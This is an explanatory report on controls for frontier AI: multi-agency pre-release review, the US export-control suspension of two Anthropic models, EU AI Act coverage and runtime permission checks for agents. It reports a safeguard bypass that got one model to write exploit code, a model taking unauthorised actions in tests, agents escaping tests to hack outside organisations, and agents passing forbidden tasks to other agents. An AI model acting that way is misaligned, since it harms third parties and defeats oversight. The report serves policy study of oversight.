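The people an AI system harms are usually not parties to the procurement contract. The claimants whom MiDAS accused of fraud had not negotiated the contract's terms and could not suspend it. They received a $20 million settlement through a class action years after the accusations.

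## What does review by several agencies add?

A contract mainly protects the buyer who signed it, but an AI model that is good at hacking threatens banks, hospitals and power companies whether or not they bought it. The main argument for having several agencies examine a model together is that no single agency understands all of these sectors well.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in old software. A finance ministry may know which payment systems still run that software, a cybersecurity agency knows how slowly hospitals install security updates, and an intelligence agency may know from classified sources which flaws foreign hackers already use. Together they can judge how much danger the model would add, which none of them could do alone. Agencies that share reports may also notice the same fault in three industries when each regulator has seen only one odd incident.

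How much another agency adds depends on how different its review is from the others. If two agencies each spot 60% of a model's dangerous abilities and their mistakes are unrelated, together they spot 84%. If both run the same tests, the second adds almost nothing.

Joint review also tends to be slow. If five agencies must all finish, and each has a 90% chance of finishing within 30 days, all five will meet the deadline only 59% of the time, assuming their delays are unrelated. An agency may also check less carefully if it expects the others to catch its mistakes. The agencies may want different things, too. One that spies on foreign computers has a reason to keep a newly found flaw secret, while one that protects hospitals wants everyone to fix it, so it matters which agency leads.

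### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary review of frontier models. It splits the lead among the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's NIST.

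Their first task is to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The benchmark will have a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director designates these models and must consult other officials, but they cannot veto the decision.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. Rules protect the developer's trade secrets and limit who sees the model. The order doesn't specify what happens if the agencies need more time or find something alarming near the end of that period.

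The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for the choice. These partners get early access so that defenders such as power companies can use the model to find and repair their own weak points before criminals get access to anything similar.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. Another clause preserves any power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

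It is already a little unclear who is in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the agencies responsible for each of the order's tasks, with the lead agency first. The NSA comes first for the benchmark and pre-release access, but the Treasury comes first for a framework under which companies disclose their models. The order treats these as parts of one job. The service also found the agencies' technical roles and resources unclear. The order depends on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse meant to coordinate repairs of software flaws.

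### NIST's earlier agreements

The government was testing frontier models before the order. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

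The government body that does this work is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the new partners' models in classified environments. NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations by then, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, but the count doesn't show how many faults the evaluations found or how many the developers fixed.

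Under the NIST agreements, one body tests the models, and the 2024 agreements let it continue after release. Testing after release is useful because outsiders often find ways around a model's safeguards only once they can use it. The 2026 order adds agencies with more classified knowledge, but its benchmark covers only cyber operations, and it provides for government access only before the first partners get the model.

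The public learns little from either arrangement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for publishing test results. CAISI issued some public assessments, but days after the order the administration reportedly told it to stop, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

### The order that took two models offline

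Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order and long before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and others helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

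Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

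The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented it. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that users could turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, every model could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

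If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. It is the right comparison, but Anthropic ran it and had a large commercial interest in the result. The government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders can't settle the question.

### Was this an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

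Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

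The difficulty is that Fable's users receive answers to their questions, while the model stays on a server. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to Canadian programmers as well as Chinese spies.

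Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal authority plausible, partly because the rules define "technology" broadly enough that it might include a model's answers about how to carry out a cyberattack. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the whole AI industry.

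The dispute ended before a court had to decide. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners, which according to Fortune (2026) had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

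In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

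### Testing a model and withdrawing it

The power to examine a model and the power to take it off the market turned out to belong to different people.

| Who | Can they test the model? | Can they keep it from the public? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under NIST's agreements | Yes, if the developer gives access | No |
| The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer gives access | No |
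| The Commerce Department, under export law | It can act without testing | Yes, by requiring a licence, though the legal basis is disputed |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say whether they reached this view before or after Lutnick sent his letter. The department has never explained publicly how the tests affected its decision.

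The episode shows that a government can get a model offline within hours, far faster than an audit or a new law could. But a licence rule for foreigners was badly suited to the problem. It doesn't cover a criminal with an American passport, and it stopped such people only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American and foreign users apart. If other models could do the same things, attackers could have used those instead. The ban also took a useful tool away from defenders, including some in allied countries, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm the ban prevented.

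The withdrawal also concerned only what people might do with the model. In July, weeks after Anthropic restored access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests without being asked to break the rules. A filter that blocks one kind of suspicious request wouldn't necessarily have prevented those actions.

A better process would offer options between approval and a worldwide shutdown. De Mooy suggests a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of set length, or a restriction under a named law. The government would have to give written reasons for each. For Fable, the government might have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique and switched the model off only if the company missed the deadline. Sacks's account suggests that officials tried something like this first, but without published records nobody can check what they asked for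 or how long they gave.

The power to withdraw a model also makes the voluntary review harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only", because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

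OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and it may have had its own reasons to be careful. But the inference is reasonable, and its effect could help or harm safety. Fear of a shutdown may persuade more developers to submit their models, which would improve coverage. It may also make them less candid, since a company that volunteers a weakness could lose its product.

### A framework that few people have read

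The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework is unclassified but unpublished, and the benchmarks and thresholds are classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

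The White House met AI companies the next day. According to the AI Now Institute, the participants, who can see the framework, include those three as well as Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

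Agencies have good reasons to keep part of the review secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them wrongly, and one that knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it. If the tests use weaknesses in real power stations, publishing the tests would help attackers find those weaknesses. A foreign spy could use even a table of results to identify which company's model was most worth stealing.

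These reasons apply to the questions, the threshold and perhaps the scores, but hardly to the framework, which the White House chose not to classify and has already shown to several companies. De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. The agencies could likewise publish the number of models they reviewed, how long each review took and how many ended in restrictions. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate the review's coverage or tell whether it has ever led a developer to fix anything.

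Secrecy also favours the companies inside the process. Stan reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. They arguably need the review most, because they can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so only a review before release can stop the harm.

Critics also object that nobody outside the NSA checks its assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark left out attacks on hospital equipment, for example, the people who designed it would be the least likely to notice. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI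 companies for money. But they do depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. An extra assessment would also take up some of the 30 days.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus might score low on all of them and never count as covered. The narrow scope has some advantages, because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking and much less about biology, and 30 days is short even for one subject. But it means the government shouldn't assume that a model is safe in general because it passes.

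Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stay out, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract hackers. An American review is unlikely to cover foreign developers such as Moonshot, even if attackers can use their models too.

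The value of review by several agencies could also depend heavily on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, wrote that a review with a deadline and no power to block a release can constrain developers only as far as the evaluator's capacity allows. It counted roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted six models a year and every review took the full 30 days, the agencies would be running two or three reviews at a time. That seems manageable unless every significant update counts as a new model.

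### The UK's forum of regulators

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a much milder form of joint review. The competition authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. It deals with everyday commercial problems, such as a bank's chatbot that gives financial advice and stores personal data, and leaves others to assess AI models' hacking ability.

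The forum cannot approve or ban anything. Each regulator still enforces its own laws, which keeps responsibility clear. The forum publishes an annual work plan, and in 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for companies whose questions fell under at least two of the four regulators. A company could get one coordinated answer for free, though the answer was informal and didn't bind the regulators.

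A House of Lords committee examined the forum in 2021. It welcomed the cooperation but concluded that the forum lacked robust ways to coordinate the regulators' aims and settle conflicts between them, and it recommended that the regulators have a legal duty to consult one another. The committee was judging the forum's design, before the advice service existed, and its conclusion doesn't show whether consumers suffered less harm. A more direct test would be to measure how often companies receive contradictory instructions from two regulators and how long the regulators take to resolve them.

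## Where do these controls fall short for systems that act autonomously?

Most after-the-fact controls work best when someone has time to examine a system's output before it does harm. Agents often leave no time for that, and several of their other features weaken particular controls.

An agent's speed mainly weakens monitoring and audits. A reviewer who needs five minutes to check an action can check 12 an hour, so an agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour would need 167 reviewers. In practice, people will check only a small share of the actions, usually after the agent has taken them.

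Incident reports and contract remedies are much less useful when an action can't be undone. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has copied it. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the company that bought the agent may get a refund from the seller, but that doesn't help the customer.

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, as Koch (2026) notes in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. Monitors that judge one action at a time will miss this. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. At a hospital, such an agent might read patient records for a report, export them to a contractor and delete the originals to save space. Each action is routine, but together they look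 like a theft. An auditor who examines a random 1% of actions has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing all three steps, so auditors should sample whole tasks.

Tests and government reviews before release are less reliable when an agent's tools and memory can change afterward. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that software that adds tools and lasting memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. If a company connects its agent to the payroll after testing, the earlier tests reveal little about what the agent might do, even though the model hasn't changed. A customer might also tell the agent that the manager has approved all refunds. If the agent stores this, it may act on it weeks later, and a test that starts with an empty memory would miss the problem.

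When several agents work together, testing each one separately isn't enough. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent barred from an action passes the job to another agent that has no such rule. An agent can also call a helper whose password opens more systems than its own. Either can happen without any intent to deceive, simply because two companies wrote the rules for their agents separately.

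Unclear responsibility weakens procurement terms and legal duties. Ansari distinguishes between a model's developer, its deployer, its users, and anyone who retrains it or builds software around it. If an agent pays a fraudster, the developer may blame the deployer's instructions, the deployer may blame the model, and both may blame the user who asked for the payment. Each may expect one of the others to report the incident. Legal research that Ansari cites found that the EU AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved.

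Models' written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence for overseers, who increasingly have to judge agents by what they do.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour, day and night, and a new fault spoils one in 10,000 of them. That makes 4.8 bad actions a day. If the fault starts at a random time and the next audit is certain to find it, the fault will last on average for half the time between audits.

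| How the company finds the fault | Average delay | Expected bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 182.5 days | 876 |
| Quarterly audit, every 90 days | 45 days | 216 |
| Alarm | 15 minutes | 0.05 |

The figure for the alarm is possible only if the alarm detects the cause of the fault, such as an unapproved update to the model. An alarm that reacts to bad actions can't go off until the first one, which comes an average of five hours after the fault starts. Even if the alarm then takes only 15 minutes, the expected number of bad actions is about 1.05.

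The example also unrealistically assumes that every audit finds the fault. The agent takes 4.3 million actions a quarter. If the auditor checks 10,000 of them at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no bad action, even if the fault was present all quarter. If each quarterly audit had a 50% chance of finding the fault, the expected number of bad actions would rise from 216 to 648.

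The calculation assumes that the agent stops as soon as someone discovers the fault. If it kept running for another two and a half hours, as OpenAI's model did in September, it would take 0.5 more bad actions on average, ten times as many as in the 15 minutes before the discovery. The calculation also assumes a single agent. A developer's faulty update could reach 1,000 copies at once, which together would take 50 bad actions in those 15 minutes.

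A fast alarm can also raise false alarms, which the table leaves out. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, it would raise about 20 an hour, or 100 for every bad action. If each one stopped the agent automatically, the agent would stop about every three minutes.

The calculation also treats all bad actions as equally harmful. One deleted database could easily do more damage than 876 duplicate emails. Even an alarm one second after an action like that is too late, so the only useful control is one that acts beforehand.

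Audits remain useful alongside alarms because they can find faults the alarms weren't designed to detect and can check whether the alarms work.

### Does the AI Act reach agents that escape?

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the EU AI Act's definitions cover agents, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It is much less clear whether the Act covers an agent that does damage before its developer has released it, as in the 2026 break-ins.

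After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, a European Commission spokesperson responded in September 2026 that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

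The text of the Act gives critics a strong argument, though. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

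The Act may still cover some unreleased models because their developers use them internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that the law does not distinguish between internal and external use, so it covers a model once a company builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises this question about a research model that OpenAI reserved for internal use, which had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's staff also used that model for everyday programming, the Act might cover it, though the exclusion for testing could still apply to the run in which it escaped.

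In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, which are not findings that they broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official from the Euronews report, who said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

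The official's reading would give developers a reason to contain their models, because an escape could lead to a fine. But the AI Office could act only after the escape, and only if it affected the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. If the agents had broken into a company that did business only in Brazil, the same failure would presumably have fallen outside the Act.

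This reading also fits poorly with the Commission's statement about the entire lifecycle. Both could be right if the duties cover a model's whole life, but only for models the developer eventually releases. But a developer may not know during a test whether it will release the model, and it could avoid the duties by not releasing its riskiest models.

Other critics accept that the Commission has the powers but doubt that they are enough. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that requests for information, which the Commission had sent to more than 30 developers, aren't enough on their own to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer can respond to a restriction by saying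 it has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out which fixes they may demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem.

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but doesn't make clear how serious they must be, as Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). According to the article, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the May incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch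 (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A company harmed by an escaped agent may also struggle to get compensation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether a developer need only say it didn't want the agent to escape, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

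Some American states have gone a little further. Illinois's AI safety law applies to development as well as deployment, according to Huxiu. Its main disclosure duties begin only with deployment, but the annual audits and internal-use risk assessments it requires could apply to a model that the developer never sells.

### Checking each action beforehand

Deployers can add controls that act earlier without waiting for lawyers to settle these questions. One such control is a permission check, in which software between the agent and its tools examines each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

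Such checks suit rules that software can apply using information available before the action, as Koch explains with the example of a purchasing agent. The software can easily check that a supplier is on an approved list or that a person has approved any purchase over €5,000, but not whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly. An audit remains the better control for fairness, which requires judgement, because a bias may show only across hundreds of purchases.

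Even a precise rule can miss a harmful sequence of actions. An agent could avoid a per-order threshold of €5,000 by placing three orders of €4,000, so the check also needs to add up recent spending.

When no simple rule covers an action, a deployer can have another AI model judge the risk, but this is less reliable than a rule. In one set of tests that Koch cites, leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. In another, a system that checked every step reduced harmful actions under attack by 65% on average. These tests used older models, and current ones may do better, but a check that still lets through about a third of harmful actions shouldn't be the only barrier.

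### Audits and permission checks in a simulation

Besanson compared after-the-fact audits with several kinds of earlier check in a simulation of a company's purchasing. In each of 50 runs, an agent placed 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and the agent had to slow down once its spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The agent was rewarded for the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break these rules.

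The table shows the average number of violations per 1,000 orders and how many cases each control sent to a person. SARC, Besanson's own design, applies checks before, during and after each action.

| Control | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Breaches of the 24-hour limit | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
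| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed rule for large orders | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| General-purpose permission checks | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

The simulation assumed that audits prevent nothing and that permission checks never fail, which guaranteed that the checks would do better in the first column. About 2.7% of the simulated orders were above €50,000, and all of them went through under audits.

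SARC's large advantage on the 24-hour limit came from a rule that slowed the agent down after a breach. Besanson acknowledges that other software with the same rule would probably do about as well. The result supports slowing an agent down when it overspends, but it is not evidence that SARC is better than similar products.

In a second set of runs, the checks could fail. When the software missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed another 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per 1,000 went through without approval. That is still 86% fewer than with audits alone, so even an imperfect permission check is worth having.

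These numbers don't predict what would happen at a real company. No attacker in the simulation hid instructions in a supplier's documents, for example, and the agent's reward was unusually bad. Besanson also assumed the delay each control adds, 21 milliseconds per step for SARC, instead of measuring it.

The main burden is probably staff time. Besanson assumed that a person needs six minutes per case, so SARC's 160 cases would take 16 hours. If an agent placed 2,000 orders an hour, the company would need 32 reviewers working at all times. Most of the cases involved first-time suppliers, so a company with a stable set of suppliers would need fewer reviewers.

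In a reply to *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung warned that supervisors can become desensitised, and that checking every action could make agents too slow to be useful. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that banks already score every transaction for risk and send only a small share to a person. This works partly because banks have many past cases of fraud to learn from. A company that has just started using agents has few examples of their mistakes, so its risk scores will be less reliable.

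### Knowing which agent acted

If a harmful action gets through, investigators need to know which agent took it and on whose behalf. An ordinary log might show only that "the purchasing system" sent a payment. Besanson proposes that each record name the person who made the request, every agent that passed it on, the agent that chose the action and the agent that carried it out. The record would also list the tool used, the permissions in force and the result of each check.

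The same chain can limit what an agent may do. Suppose a manager who may spend €10,000 asks a purchasing agent with a €5,000 limit to buy laptops. That agent passes the order to a payment agent that can send up to €50,000. Under Besanson's rule, the lowest limit in the chain applies, so the payment agent may spend only €5,000 on this order. If it could use its own limit, passing the order along would raise the spending limit from €5,000 to €50,000.

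Besanson leaves two problems open. An attacker might make the chain so long that nobody can follow it. When agents from different companies trade with each other, one company can't make the other's agent follow its rules or keep its records.

Records are also useful only if nobody can change them undetected. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends linking each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain. A company that controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the edited entry onwards, so it would be safer for an outsider to hold a copy. The fingerprints also can't reveal an action that was never logged.

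Even a complete record may not settle who is responsible. Wehrung argues that the most important question about an agent that reads, exports and deletes data is why somebody gave it all three permissions. The record should therefore also state who granted each permission and why.

### Limits and a way to stop

Limits on access, like spending limits in a contract, work even if nobody recognises a harmful action. An agent without a password for patient records can't leak them through that system, however badly it reasons. Koch adds that limited access makes permissions easier to check, because the software has fewer kinds of action to cover. In the delay example, if the 216 bad actions were payments and the bank capped each one at €100, the company could lose at most €21,600.

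Limiting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful, so deployers may loosen the limits whenever the agent gets stuck. A deployer who adds one permission a week may not remember by the end of the year why the agent needed most of them. Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them would help.

Switching off the model is not enough to stop an agent, which may have scheduled tasks for later, started other agents or created new accounts. A proper stop also cancels the agent's passwords and pending actions, stops any agents it started and leaves unfinished work in a safe state. An abrupt stop could lose data if, for example, an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted some of the old copies before writing the new ones.

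Deployers need regular stop drills as much as OpenAI does. Our example agent can take another 33 actions for each minute it takes to stop it. By the rule of three, even 30 drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

Much of the technology for these additions already exists. Ansari rated 20 controls that governments or companies could apply while a model is in use, and found that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five. But the ratings measure whether the technology is available, not how much harm it prevents.

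The ratings also assume a deployer who wants the controls to work. Ansari considered none of the 20 controls adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Controls outside the model can still work after that. For example, a fraudster can run an open-weight agent without permission checks, but the victim's bank can still refuse the payment.

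## Are the controls enough when used together?

Each of the four controls has gaps, so the case for relying on them depends largely on how well each one catches problems the others miss. The results of one control can be used in the next, or several controls can test for the same fault separately.

### From a test result to an order

Suppose a city tests an AI agent that pays housing grants and finds that it sometimes pays twice when an applicant sends the same form twice. The city's contract then sets a limit of one duplicate per 1,000 payments and requires the seller to log every payment. A year later, an auditor compares the logs with the bank's records and finds four duplicates per 1,000. The auditor tells the state regulator, which orders the seller to fix the agent everywhere, including in cities that never tested for the fault.

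This chain has four handovers: from test to contract, contract to logs, logs to audit, and audit to regulator. If each independently works 80% of the time, the regulator can act on only 41% of such faults.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives two examples of gaps between federal purchasing and later testing. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. To meet a deadline, they used an existing contract whose terms didn't let them require the vendor to test the system after the award. In the other case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. An agency is unlikely to have written testing terms for a feature it didn't request.

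The contract may also fail to produce usable evidence. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a military AI programme, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and are adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts. A different FEMA team couldn't share its damage-assessment system's results with state and federal partners because the agency had not obtained the data rights.

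GSA's March draft clause would have helped with data rights by counting outputs and logs as government data. However, it excluded performance metrics that contain no government data, so an agency might have had a record of everything a system did but not the seller's figures on how often it failed.

In Illinois, the weak point may be the handover from the auditor to the state. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the Attorney General gets a redacted report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so the evidence should still exist if there is a lawsuit. But the penalties apply only to violations of the Act, so the Attorney General can't seek one if the auditor finds a danger that doesn't violate it.

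GAO also found that four large agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so one agency might never learn about a testing term that worked well at another. All four agreed to start doing so. GAO chose the 13 purchases it studied for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are.

One handover, from the government's model testers (CAISI) to its central buyer (GSA), has improved, at least on paper. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced that CAISI would help GSA develop guidelines for testing AI before use and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

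### The arithmetic of layers

A system that needs every control to work is less reliable than any one of its controls, but controls that check for the same faults can together catch more than any one would alone. If four controls each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only about 0.8% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all four.

Now suppose all four controls rely on the developer's records and 20% of faults leave no trace there. Each control still misses 30% of faults overall, so it must miss 12.5% of the faults that leave a trace (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The share that all four miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴, or about 20%. That is about 200 of the 1,000 faults instead of eight, although each control's separately measured miss rate is unchanged.

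A fifth control that used the same records would barely help, because almost none of the 200 remaining faults appear in them. A control that drew on other information, such as victims' complaints, would cut the 200 to about 100 even if it missed half of all faults. A government adding a control should therefore care more about where the control gets its information than about what share of faults it catches.

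Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for building AI systems that behave safely. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. They compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that defeat one also defeat others. They left out safety evaluations, but called them a promising extra layer because evaluations work so differently from the other methods.

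### What the controls have in common

The controls' largest shared dependency is information from the developer. The developer supplies the model that testers examine, the documents that auditors read and much of what government reviewers see, while buyers usually get their logs from the seller. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those who wanted more depended on the company's goodwill, and regulators rarely saw the contracts.

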